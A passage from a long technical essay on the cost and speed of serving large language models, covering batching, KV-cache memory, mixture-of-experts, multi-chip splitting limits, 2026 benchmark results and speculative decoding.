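The cheapest way to run this model therefore gives 300 agents 47 tokens per second each, about nine times as fast as people read non-fiction. Operators have to trade cost against speed only above that rate. Running more slowly saves nothing, so Pope doubts that a "slow mode" for coding agents could be much cheaper. Discounts for overnight work have to come mostly from other savings, such as using chips that would otherwise sit idle.

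The dollar figures depend on the GPU's rental price. mlechner's blog post *The Economics of LLM Inference* gives prices from February 2026 that range from just over $1 an hour for an H100 reserved for three years to $6.88 for one rented on demand from Amazon. At those prices, a million tokens would cost about $6 to $41 with one user and 2 to 14 cents with 300, so batching cuts the cost 300-fold at either price.

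Real chips also fall short of their rated speeds. Erdil assumes they sustain 75% of their rated bandwidth and 70% of their rated arithmetic speed, which makes the pass 28 milliseconds and the lowest cost about 6 cents. Actual services can do worse. *RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026) measured only 32% of peak bandwidth during decode when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was split across four H100s. Each chip held only small pieces of the model, and fixed delays took up much of the time.

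Scheduling software collects requests as they come, since they don't arrive in groups of 300. Pope compares this to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds, whether or not it is full. A request that just misses one departure waits up to 20 milliseconds for the next, then another 20 for the pass itself. This delay is tiny compared with the time an agent spends on a whole answer.

Batches are harder to keep full at night and at weekends, when demand falls. As mlechner points out, companies that develop their own models can use the spare chips for training and research, while a business hosting one model for its own staff pays for idle chips.

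### Energy per token

Batching saves energy for the same reason it saves money. Adiletta and colleagues use a figure of 3.44 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for reading one bit from HBM3e, the stacked memory on recent AI chips. At that rate, reading 70 gigabytes takes about 1.9 joules. All of that energy goes into one token when there is a single user, but when 300 users share the read, each token's share is about 0.006 joules.

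The arithmetic takes the same energy per token at any batch size. Adiletta and colleagues measured about 1 picojoule per 16-bit operation on a busy H100. If 8-bit operations take half as much, the 140 billion operations behind each token use 0.07 joules. The total then falls from 2.0 joules per token at a batch size of 1 to 0.08 at 300, a factor of 26. Most of that saving comes by a batch size of 28, where reading and arithmetic use equal amounts of energy, so larger batches can at most halve the total. The cost in dollars still falls tenfold beyond that point.

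This calculation leaves out the power that the rest of the chip draws. In the tests on four H100s, decode used 34% of each chip's rated power, or about 240 watts. That is 5 joules over a 21-millisecond pass, and reading the memory would account for 38% of it. Newer memory will lower the energy further. *The Bandwidth Tax*, by bepresearch, collects manufacturers' figures that put the energy efficiency of the next generation, HBM4, 20 to 40% above that of HBM3E.

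*Understanding Efficiency* (2026) measured the same early fall in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Energy per output token dropped quickly as the batch grew, then flattened. During prefill, however, energy per token rose with batch size, because the software padded short prompts with blank tokens to match the longest one in the batch, and larger batches wasted more work on this padding.

### A test of "free batching"

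*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, published in August 2026, looked for the range in which extra requests take almost no extra time. The researchers ran a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100 with 512-token prompts and measured the time to the first output token.

| Batch size | Time | Prompt tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.2 ms | 85 |
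| 2 | 25.4 ms | 150 |
| 4 | 28.7 ms | 220 |
| 8 | 45.3 ms | 121 |

With a batch size of 4, the machine did four times the work in only 14% more time than with a batch size of 1. At 8, the extra requests no longer fit into nearly the same time, and efficiency fell.

The free range in this test came from idle time on the GPU, so it doesn't confirm Erdil's formula with a much smaller critical batch size. The test mostly measured prefill, in which all the tokens of a prompt share each reading of the parameters. A single 512-token prompt already exceeds the 300 or so tokens needed to keep the arithmetic units busy, so the formula predicts no free range. But the GPU spent most of the 25 milliseconds waiting for instructions from the main processor, and the extra prompts fitted into that time. At a batch size of 1, the power that the chip draws while only holding the model accounted for 61% of the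 energy.

The study's results for longer outputs are more relevant to agents. When the same small model wrote 512 tokens after a 512-token prompt on an H200, a batch of 16 used 11.2 times less energy per token than a single request. That is close to the sixteenfold saving that perfect sharing would give, though idle time probably explains part of this gain too. The study used only single GPUs, models of at most about 14 billion parameters and batches of at most 16, so it doesn't show how large a batch can get before it slows each request when a commercial service runs a large model.

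### Why long contexts break the pattern

With a 4,096-token prompt, the saving from a batch of 16 shrank from 11.2 times to 3.7 times. For each earlier token in the prompt and the output, the model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, in the KV cache. The chip has to read all of them again for every new token. Two agents working on different files have different caches, so the chip has to read each one separately. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) says this is why, at any batch size, memory bandwidth limits attention, the part of the model that uses the cache.

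If each request has L tokens of context and each of those takes up k bytes in the cache, the reading time per token becomes

pN/(bB) + Lk/B.

Larger batches shrink the first term towards zero but leave the second as it was.

The caches also take up memory. *FlashAccel* (2026) gives the example of a GPU with 64 gigabytes of parameters and 16 gigabytes left over. At 8,000 tokens of context, each request needs about 2 gigabytes, so the largest batch is 8. The 70-gigabyte model in the earlier example would leave room for only five such requests. The H100 would take 24 milliseconds to read its full memory, and a million tokens would cost about $2.70, far more than 4 cents.

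Operators get around the lack of space by spreading the model over several chips. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for the model and 285 of these requests. If we ignore the time the chips need to exchange results, a million tokens would cost about 38 cents. Of that, 34 cents pays for reading the caches, and a larger batch would not reduce this part. So even 8,000 tokens of context, about 6,000 words, raises the lowest possible cost almost tenfold.

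Agents often work with much more text than that, because they keep the files they have read and the output of their tools. Erdil worked out the cost for Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters whose cache takes up about 360 kilobytes per token. At 100,000 tokens of context, the chips must read 36 gigabytes of cache for every token they write. The parameters take up 244 gigabytes, so with more than about seven requests the caches take longer to read than the model. At $2 an hour, 36 gigabytes of reading costs

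36 GB ÷ 3.3 TB per second × $2 per hour = $6.06 per million tokens.

The arithmetic on the parameters would cost only about 14 cents if the arithmetic units ran at full speed. An operator can keep them busier by mixing long requests with short ones, but Erdil expects only limited gains from this.

The trade-off between speed and cost is therefore very different for an agent with a long history. In the short-context example, 299 other users could join without slowing anyone. At 100,000 tokens, each additional agent adds 11 milliseconds of reading to every pass, divided by the number of chips holding the model, and agents beyond the first few barely lower the cost for the others. Adiletta and colleagues give this as one reason why services built for low delay run small batches.

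Tests on real hardware support this. In *RetroInfer* (2025), an A100 running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could fit only four requests of 128,000 tokens each, and throughput barely rose beyond three. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) traced a similar plateau at large batch sizes to attention, which had used up the available memory bandwidth in every model tested. *SLIM* (2026) describes the causes of this plateau as still poorly characterised, but the uncertainty is about how attention, memory traffic and arithmetic interact near the limit, not about whether each request has to read its own cache.

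Agents can also create long contexts by writing long answers. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model, given 512-token prompts in batches of 16, used 0.55 joules per token when its answers were 128 tokens long and 2.4 joules per token when they were 8,192 tokens long.

### Smaller caches

Requests in a batch cannot share a cache, so developers have tried to shrink it. Attention runs many searches through the earlier text in parallel, and each search originally had its own stored keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several searches share one set. Mistral Large 2 uses groups of 12, which makes its cache a twelfth of the size. Erdil estimates that groups would have to be closer to 100 before memory stopped being the limit at long contexts.

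The V3 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek uses a different approach, called multi-head latent attention. It stores one compressed vector per token in each layer and computes attention directly from it. This reduces the cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth of Mistral's. The next table gives the cost of reading each model's cache, at the same price and bandwidth as before.

| Context (tokens) | Mistral Large 2: cache read per new token | Cost per million tokens | DeepSeek-V3: cache read per new token | Cost per million tokens |
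|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36 GB | $0.06 | 0.06 GB | $0.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 GB | $0.61 | 0.6 GB | $0.10 |
| 100,000 | 36 GB | $6.06 | 6 GB | $1.01 |

Working with latent attention's compressed vectors takes about four times as much arithmetic in attention, and from around 10,000 tokens of context that arithmetic can become the bottleneck. Requests can't share this arithmetic because each has its own text. Latent attention therefore makes long contexts less expensive to serve, but adding requests to a batch can still slow the whole batch down.

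The leading companies don't publish the size of their caches, but Pope tried to infer the size of Google's from its prices. Google charged 50% more for Gemini 3.1 on requests above 200,000 tokens. Pope assumed that reading the cache starts to take longer than the arithmetic at about that length, and guessed that the model uses 100 billion parameters per token. The cache would then be only about 1.7 kilobytes per token. If that is right, reading the cache at 200,000 tokens would add about 6 cents per million tokens to Google's costs, far less than the table suggests. But the estimate depends on his guess about the model's size and on the assumption that prices closely follow costs. Pope called the result plausible but perhaps a little small.

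Models can also use sparse attention, which means skipping most of the earlier text and reading only the parts that seem relevant. Pope considers this a big improvement with a limit, because a model that reads too little of its context gives worse answers.

### Sparse experts need larger batches

DeepSeek-V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model. Much of each layer consists of separate blocks, called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. By Pope's figures it uses about 37 billion of its 700 billion parameters for any one token. That cuts the arithmetic, but different tokens need different experts, so a batch soon needs nearly all of them. If each token uses one expert in 32, chosen at random, the expected share of experts that the chips must read is

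1 − (31/32)^b.

A single request uses 3% of the experts, a batch of 32 uses 64%, and a batch of 100 uses 96%. In small batches, each new request uses experts that the others don't, so it adds reading time as well as arithmetic. Requests share the reading efficiently only once the batch is large enough to use almost every expert.

The critical batch size rises too, to roughly 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters, because the chips read all the parameters but do arithmetic with only a few per token. Pope used a ratio of 8 for DeepSeek's model and got more than 2,000 requests, though the parameter counts he quotes give a ratio of 19 and a batch of about 5,700. He adds that operators usually run batches two or three times larger than the formula gives, because real hardware is less efficient than the formula assumes.

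A batch of 2,000 requests with a pass every 15 to 20 milliseconds produces about 128,000 tokens per second. Pope estimated that this is about a thousandth of Gemini's worldwide traffic, so a large provider can easily fill such a batch, but a small company running its own copy of a model probably can't.

Models use more energy per token when few requests share a batch. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* compared OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, with an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model. For a single short request, OLMoE used 22.5 joules per token and the ordinary model used 2.4. In a batch of 16, the figures were 1.8 and 0.4. Much of the difference between the models probably comes from the overhead of sending tokens to many small blocks, in addition to the memory traffic.

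### Many copies of one mind

Jacob Cannell, who has written about the physical limits of brains and computers, concluded from the memory bottleneck that GPUs make it cheap to run many copies of one mind, but not many different minds. By his estimate, a GPU does about as much arithmetic as a brain but has roughly a thousand times less memory and memory bandwidth. Holding one brain-sized network therefore takes about a thousand GPUs, which together can do a thousand times more arithmetic than one such mind needs. They can use all of that capacity only by running about a thousand instances that share the same parameters, so running one instance costs nearly as much as running a thousand. A thousand minds with different parameters would need a thousand such clusters.

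A reader asked why the same GPUs couldn't run a single mind hundreds of times faster. Cannell answered that spare arithmetic capacity doesn't help, because each step of the mind's thought requires reading all its parameters again, and the GPUs are already reading memory at full speed. Erdil's formula describes the same mechanism, and Cannell's factor of a thousand is a rough version of the critical batch size. Operators can speed up a single request by splitting the model over more chips than it needs, but only up to a point.

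Cannell's description fits how companies serve agents now, as far as the parameters are concerned. Thousands of customers' agents run on one set of parameters and differ only in their context: their instructions, the files they have read and the work they have done so far. But context can make two agents quite different in what they know and what they are trying to do. Cannell notes that each agent's input and output tokens are unique to its history.

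The amount of extra reading an agent adds to a batch therefore depends on how it differs from the others. With Mistral Large 2, an agent with its own 100,000-token history adds 36 gigabytes of reading per token, while an agent with its own parameters would add 244. With DeepSeek-V3 the figures are 6 and about 700, though a single request would need only a fraction of the experts. Separate memories require much less reading than separate minds in Cannell's sense, and they require less still as caches shrink. Agents in the same batch can't have different training, so a customer who retrains the whole model for a special purpose needs enough requests to fill a separate batch.

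Batching also raises the philosophical question of whether a batch contains one mind or many. In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, Shiller (2025) supposes for the sake of argument that a language model answering a single chat would be conscious, then considers a cluster that interweaves the computations for many chats. He presents as coherent both the view that the cluster can hold many interwoven minds and the view that it can hold at most one.

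If agents learned on the job by updating their parameters, they would diverge and lose the benefit of shared reading, unless their developer could merge what the copies had learned. One commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a post about running very many copies of a model, doubted that separately trained versions can be combined. Another replied that ordinary training already does this, since thousands of GPUs each work on different data and share their updates. But those GPUs share updates often, so their copies stay similar. Merging agents that had worked separately for months would be much harder.

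## Splitting a model across chips and the limit on speed

Memory bandwidth limits a 70-billion-parameter model on one H100 to about 47 tokens per second. To go faster, an operator splits the model across several chips, so that each one reads only its share. If the chips could exchange results instantly, eight of them would run the model eight times as fast at the same cost per token. But the exchanges take time, and on ordinary GPUs they are the main limit on speed.

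### Steinhardt's argument for very fast models

In *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt worked out how far splitting could go. A forward pass is one run through the model's layers. Most of the computation is multiplying a matrix of parameters by a matrix of inputs, which has one column for each request in the batch.

An operator can divide this work along the rows of the parameter matrix, along its columns, and across the requests. Suppose each chip handles a block of m by m parameters for b requests. Its arithmetic is then proportional to m²b, its parameter reads to m², and its data exchange with other chips to mb. Halving both m and b leaves each chip with an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the reads and data exchange. If all three took equally long before, the step now takes a quarter of the time, and the arithmetic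 units are busy for only half of that time.

The operator needs eight times as many chips for a quarter of the time, so each token uses twice as much chip time. Quadrupling the speed therefore doubles the cost per token. More generally, a model can run k² times as fast at k times the cost per token.

The first few splits can increase speed at no extra cost. In Steinhardt's example, one A100 takes 25 microseconds to multiply a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by 256 inputs. Four A100s, each with a quarter of the matrix, take about 6 microseconds, so the total chip time, and therefore the cost, stays about the same.

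Steinhardt estimated that a large cluster of A100s could do each multiplication in 4 to 5 microseconds, including 1.5 microseconds for delays in moving data. Chinchilla, a model with 160 multiplications in sequence, would then take about 0.7 milliseconds per token, or 1,400 tokens per second. Steinhardt noted that delays in moving data would eventually stop the quadrupling, but left that limit out of the analysis.

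*What will GPT 2030 look like* (Steinhardt, 2023) used the rule in a forecast. Steinhardt assumed that people think at 380 words a minute, or 8.4 tokens per second, which was almost exactly GPT-4's speed in April 2023. The median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, or about 42 tokens per second, with a range from half to 20 times human speed. Going faster seemed to offer users little, but anyone willing to pay five times as much per operation could run a model at 125 times human speed, or about 1,060 tokens per second.

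By the same rule, running agents faster on a fixed set of chips means running fewer of them. One copy of a model running k² times faster can take the place of k³ copies. Chips that run 1.8 million agents at five times human speed could therefore run 14,400 at 125 times human speed. Steinhardt's example has 360,000 agents at the higher speed, but it counts only the total amount of computing. Running them all at once would take 25 times as many chips.

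### How delays between chips limit speed

Erdil asked in 2025 why, if Steinhardt's rule held, companies didn't serve models much faster. He found that the main reason was the delay Steinhardt had set aside.

When several chips share a matrix, each computes only part of every sum. Before the next multiplication can start, the chips have to add up their partial results and distribute the totals, an operation called an all-reduce. Each layer of a standard model has four multiplications in sequence, so it needs four all-reduces.

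Even a tiny message takes about a microsecond to get from one GPU to the next. If R chips form a ring, adding up their partial results takes R − 1 hops, and sending the totals to every chip takes another R − 1. Together, these two steps are called an all-reduce. With G chips in all, the most efficient split cuts the matrix about equally along its rows and columns. Only about √G chips then take part in each sum, so each all-reduce takes 2(√G − 1) hops.

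Let D be the number of layers times four times the delay of one hop, and let M be the time that a single chip would need to read the whole model. Then

time per token = 2D(√G − 1) + M/G.

The first term is communication, which grows with the number of chips. The second is reading, which shrinks. The formula assumes short contexts and the critical batch size, at which arithmetic takes no longer than reading. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to G is zero:

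D/√G − M/G² = 0, which gives G = (M/D)^(2/3).

Putting this value back into the formula gives the shortest possible time per token:

3 × D^(2/3) × M^(1/3) − 2D.

Beyond this number of chips, adding more makes the model slower, however much the operator is willing to spend.

One H100 would take 42.4 milliseconds to read Llama 3 70B at 16 bits per parameter, if the model fit in its memory. The model has 80 layers, so D is 0.32 milliseconds. The last column of the table compares the cost per token with what it would be if the chips lost no time to communication.

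| H100s | Reading | Communication | Tokens per second | Relative cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 10.6 ms | 0.6 ms | 89 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 2.7 ms | 1.9 ms | 219 | 1.7 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 0.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 194 | 7.8 |

The fastest setup uses 26 GPUs and, according to Erdil, generates 234 tokens per second. Going from 2 GPUs to 4 almost doubles the speed and raises the cost per token by 5%, while going from 16 to 26 raises the speed by 7% and the cost per token by 51%.

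Communication delay also matters more than memory bandwidth. In the formula for large models, doubling the bandwidth cuts the shortest time per token by about 20%, while halving the delay cuts it by 37%. Designers can reduce the delay by changing the model. For example, Google's PaLM models ran two parts of each layer in parallel, which can reduce the four all-reduces to two. With that change, a 70-billion-parameter model could reach about 360 tokens per second in this calculation.

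### Why larger models are slower

When M is much larger than D, the shortest time per token is close to 3 × D^(2/3) × M^(1/3). M is proportional to the number of parameters, N, and D to the number of layers. Developers usually make larger models both wider and deeper, and in one well-known family of models the number of layers grew roughly as N^(1/4). The time per token then grows as

N^(1/4 × 2/3) × N^(1/3) = N^(1/2).

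Top speed falls with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. Adding layers slows a model more than widening it. Doubling the number of layers doubles the time per token, while doubling the width raises it by only about 60%, even though that quadruples the number of parameters.

Erdil checked this rule against measurements that Reiner Pope and colleagues made in 2022 on Google's TPU chips. Their best times per token for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds. Given the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. It also works for Llama models on Nvidia chips. Given 400 tokens per second for the 8-billion-parameter model, it predicts 135 for the 70-billion-parameter model, which Fireworks served at about 150.

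The close match is partly luck. According to Erdil, the simple model ignores several effects that should slow large models further, but these seem to cancel out. The rule also applies only to models that use all their parameters for every token. In Erdil's full model, DeepSeek-V3 has a higher top speed than Llama 3 70B despite having about ten times as many parameters, because a single request uses only a few of its experts.

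### Why top speed costs more than three times the minimum

According to the formula, chips running a large model at its top speed spend about twice as long communicating as reading. They do useful work a third of the time, so each token costs three times the minimum. For Llama 3 70B the factor is 2.6, as the table shows. If no other factors mattered, almost every provider could afford to run at nearly full speed.

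But the formula includes only the delay before data starts to arrive, not the time needed to transfer it. The amount of data in an all-reduce grows with the batch, because every request has its own intermediate results. Erdil estimates that with 100 requests per GPU and a typical large model, sending this data adds about 16 microseconds to each all-reduce on a server with eight H100s. Across 320 all-reduces, this adds about 5 milliseconds per token, more than the entire minimum time for Llama 3 70B.

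Operators can reduce this traffic by running smaller batches, but then fewer users share each reading of the parameters. This is why high speed costs so much more in practice. Steinhardt's estimate included network bandwidth, but it assumed 2 terabytes a second for each eight-GPU machine, while the H100 servers in Erdil's paper have 0.4 terabytes a second.

Erdil's full model adds the limits on bandwidth and replaces the one-microsecond hops with delays from Nvidia's software. Each all-reduce takes at least 6.8 microseconds, and starting each multiplication takes about 4 more. Over 320 steps, these fixed delays add up to 3.5 milliseconds per token, which alone would keep Llama 3 70B below 290 tokens per second on any number of chips. With 8-bit parameters, Llama's top speed in the full model is 152 tokens per second on 24 H100s, about half the simple formula's figure. It rises to 189 with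 speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

The cost per token rises well before the top speed. One efficient setup in the full model serves Llama 3 70B at 107 tokens per second, using seven GPUs and speculative decoding. Its batch of 136 requests is less than half the critical size. At $2 per GPU-hour, a million tokens cost 27 cents, nearly five times the minimum of about 6 cents for the arithmetic alone.

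### What speed costs on 2026 hardware

Providers' curves are now public for many open models. InferenceX, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, runs these models on nearly every recent AI chip and records throughput and cost at each serial speed. For example, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) report in *InferenceX v2* that on Nvidia's B200 chips, a million output tokens from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model the same size as DeepSeek-V3, cost about $0.56 at 50 tokens per second and about $4 at 125.

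That is seven times the cost for 2.5 times the speed. Under Steinhardt's rule, the cost would have been 1.6 times as high. The measured trade-off is close to the reverse of the rule, with the cost rising about fourfold when the speed doubles.

The elasticity of cost with respect to speed makes such comparisons easier. It is the percentage by which the cost per token rises when serial speed rises by 1%. An elasticity of 1 means doubling the speed doubles the cost per token. The elasticity is 0.5 for Steinhardt's rule and 2.1 for the B200 example.

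The early InferenceX tests used requests of fixed length, typically 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, August 2026) introduced tests that replay 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In these sessions, the context grows with each step, and the agents stop to call tools and sometimes start sub-agents. In the tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output.

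In the next table, the first five rows come from tests with fixed-length requests to DeepSeek R1, and the other four come from AgentX. B300 chips come in eight-GPU servers, while a GB300 rack holds 72 chips of the same generation. The last column shows what doubling the speed would cost if the elasticity stayed constant.

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Rise in cost | Elasticity | Cost of doubling the speed |
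|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, H100 | 45 to 71 | 2.6 times | 2.1 | 4.4 times |
| DeepSeek R1, H100 | 71 to 97 | 1.8 times | 1.9 | 3.8 times |
| DeepSeek R1, B300 | 45 to 71 | 1.5 times | 0.9 | 1.9 times |
| DeepSeek R1, B300 | 71 to 97 | 2.1 times | 2.4 | 5.1 times |
| DeepSeek R1, GB300 rack | 45 to 71 | 1.2 times | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
| GLM 5.3, GB300 rack | 152 to 213 | 1.5 times | 1.3 | 2.5 times |
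| GLM 5.3, GB300 rack | 213 to 274 | 2.8 times | 4.1 | 17 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300 rack | 103 to 168 | 3.8 times | 2.7 | 6.6 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300 rack | 168 to 234 | 3.6 times | 3.9 | 15 times |

The DeepSeek R1 data come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Chip comparison* and *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, and from a separate SemiAnalysis comparison of the rack with the H100. The DeepSeek V4 Pro data come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison*. SemiAnalysis estimates the values at these speeds by interpolating between measured points.

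Newer hardware makes extra speed cheap at the low end of the speed range. On the GB300 rack, raising DeepSeek R1 from 45 to 71 tokens per second adds about 20% to the cost per token. The higher speed is 13 times as fast as people read non-fiction. Near the top of the range, doubling the speed would cost at least 15 times as much where it is possible, but usually it isn't possible at any price. For example, the cost curves for DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's B200 and GB300 stop at 284 tokens per second.

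Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 was therefore too low for ordinary service and too high for premium service on GPUs. Every speed in the table is above his median forecast of 42 tokens per second. But on the GB300 rack, GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters, speeds up only from 152 to 274 tokens per second when the cost quadruples. That top speed is about 50 times human reading speed, but Steinhardt forecast 1,060 tokens per second for five times the cost.

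Throughput per megawatt also falls as speed rises. In the GLM 5.3 tests, SemiAnalysis reports 7.4 million tokens per second per megawatt at the lowest of the three speeds and 1.7 million at the highest. It assigns each chip a fixed 2.1 kilowatts, whatever the chip draws, so throughput per megawatt and per dollar fall by exactly the same proportion.

AgentX lists a cost of 4 cents per million tokens for GLM 5.3 at 152 tokens per second. The figure looks low because those tokens include input as well as output. At that speed the test ran about 56 sessions at once, which together could generate at most 8,500 tokens per second, but the listed throughput is 15,727 tokens per second for each chip. Most of these tokens must be input, mainly earlier context already in the KV cache. The ratios between costs at different speeds are more informative than the absolute costs, since every test replays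 the same sessions.

Serial speed in these tests also excludes the wait for the first token. Quilici and colleagues found that some setups combined high throughput with good speed only with a much longer wait before the answer began. One software change raised output throughput by 141% but lengthened the median wait from 36.5 to 59 seconds. For a 413-token output, a faster stream of tokens could save far less time than the extra 22.5 seconds of waiting.

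### What larger racks changed

An H100 server links eight GPUs through NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. Data going to another server travels over a slower network. Nvidia's NVL72 racks, which include the GB200 and GB300, extend NVLink to 72 GPUs. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to any other in the rack, compared with 50 to 100 over a typical network between servers.

This helps most with mixture-of-experts models, which operators can split by putting whole experts on different chips. DeepSeek R1, for example, chooses eight of 256 experts in each layer to process a token. On one eight-GPU server, each chip holds 32 experts per layer. Across 64 GPUs, each chip holds only four, which leaves more memory for the requests' caches. Those four experts receive tokens from all 64 chips, so more tokens share each reading of the parameters. However, traffic between chips is heavy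 because every chip may have to send tokens to every other.

At high speeds the batches are too small to benefit. Four requests use at most 32 of the 256 experts, so some chips may sit idle while others process several tokens. Patel and colleagues found that for batches of up to 16 it was better to cut every expert into slices and give each chip a slice, as in Erdil's simple model. Batches this small fit on a single server and send too little data to fill even the slower network. Delay limits their speed, and more bandwidth doesn't remove it.

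The GB200 and B200 use the same processor design, so comparing them isolates much of the rack's effect. At 60 tokens per second, each GPU in the GB200 rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200 in an ordinary server. At 130 tokens per second, the rack had almost no advantage, and it cost more per token.

The AgentX results are less consistent. One SemiAnalysis comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same crossover. At 96 tokens per second, a GB300 in a rack had 2.4 times the throughput of a B200 in a server, but at 159 the B200 was 15% ahead. In the data behind the table above, though, the GB300 has about three times the throughput it had in that comparison at a similar speed, with 21,937 tokens per second per chip at 168. The B300 servers in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* reached 11,971 at 151, so on these figures the rack stays ahead at high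 speed too. SemiAnalysis reruns its tests when the software changes, which probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of GB300 results.

Software can also eliminate the rack's advantage. For another Chinese model, MiniMax M3, Quilici and colleagues found that B200 and B300 servers gave more throughput per dollar than the racks. The software that assigns requests to chips could become a bottleneck, and nobody had yet tuned the programs for spreading this model across many chips.

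Racks also did better than single servers in a second benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) sets a minimum speed of 20, 60 or 180 tokens per second and counts how many coding agents a system can serve at that speed for each megawatt its chips draw. Nvidia tuned the B300 and GB300 systems for this test itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the older H200, so part of the gap between generations may come from differences in tuning.

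Racks account for only part of the improvement since the H100. For DeepSeek R1 at 71 tokens per second, a B300 in an ordinary server had 14 times the throughput of an H100, and putting the chips in a rack multiplied this by another 1.8. Operators can also more than double the speed and still pay less, since the H100 costs $0.44 per million tokens at 45 tokens per second, while the B300 costs $0.33 at 97. Erdil estimates that the moves from the V100 to the A100 and from the A100 to the H100 each raised the speed available at a given cost by only about 25%.

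### How to read the largest claims

A new chip's advantage over an older one depends heavily on the speed at which they are compared. The older chip's throughput collapses as it approaches its top speed, so the ratio can become almost arbitrarily large. Patel and colleagues found that Nvidia's newer systems produced 9.7 times as many DeepSeek R1 tokens per dollar as the H100 at 40 tokens per second, and up to 65 times as many at 116. The larger figure applies only to operators who would otherwise run H100s near their top speed.

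NVIDIA, which sells the chips, emphasises the large ratios in its account of AgentX. It reports that the GB300 rack delivers up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of an H200 server on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The second figure is a poor measure of the hardware because, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, the H200's generation needs specially tuned software to serve this model at high speed, and nobody had written it.

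NVIDIA also reports that its next system, the Vera Rubin rack, delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 at 160 tokens per second on DeepSeek V4 Pro. NVIDIA measured this itself, and SemiAnalysis had yet to review it. This gain, too, depends on the speed chosen for the comparison. In the SemiAnalysis comparison that favoured the B200 at high speed, the GB300's throughput fell by 93% between 96 and 159 tokens per second. If a new system's throughput merely held steady over that range, its advantage over the GB300 would grow by a factor of 15.

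## Decoding methods and chips built for speed

A GPU takes several milliseconds to run a large model once, and ordinary decoding produces only one token per run. Newer decoding methods produce several tokens per run, and specialised chips make each run shorter.

### Speculative decoding

Some tokens are much easier to predict than others. Almost any model can finish the phrase "the United States of", so a large model is wasted on the last word. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, let a small model guess the next few tokens and had the large model check them. Checking is quick because the guesses already exist as text, so the large model can process them in parallel, as it does with a prompt. One round has four steps:

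1. The small model drafts a few tokens, one after another.
2. The large model processes all the drafts in a single pass and computes its own probabilities at each position.
3. The software goes through the drafts in order. It accepts each one with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q, where p is the large model's probability for that token and q is the small model's.
4. At the first rejection, it discards that draft and all later ones, and draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q). If it accepts every draft, it draws one extra token from the large model's probabilities.

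Each round therefore adds at least one token, and the large model never needs more passes than it would without drafts.

The acceptance rule, a form of rejection sampling, gives every possible text the same probability it would have if the large model wrote alone. Suppose the next word can only be "cat" or "dog". The large model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, while the small model gives them 80% and 20%. Because the small model drafts "cat" too often, the software accepts only 60/80, or 75%, of those drafts, so "cat" comes out in 60% of rounds. The software always accepts "dog", which the small model drafts in 20% of rounds. In the remaining 20%, it rejects "cat" and replaces it with "dog", which brings "dog" to 40%.

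*LoopSpec* (2026) notes that this guarantee holds for any valid source of drafts, so a poor draft model wastes time but does not make the answers worse. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) adds only that rounding in the hardware can cause tiny differences.

### Tokens per pass

If the software accepts each draft with the same probability α, independently of the others, then k drafts give on average

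(1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α) tokens per pass.

In the cat-and-dog example, α is 0.8. With five drafted tokens, the formula gives (1 − 0.8^6) / 0.2 = 3.69 tokens per pass. Each additional drafted token adds less than the one before, because it counts only if all the earlier ones were right. The large model also has to process every drafted token, including the ones the software throws away.

| Drafts per pass | Tokens per pass at 80% acceptance | Large model's arithmetic per token, relative to ordinary decoding |
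|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 2.44 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 2.95 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 3.69 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 4.57 | 2.41 |

Even unlimited drafts would give only five tokens per pass.

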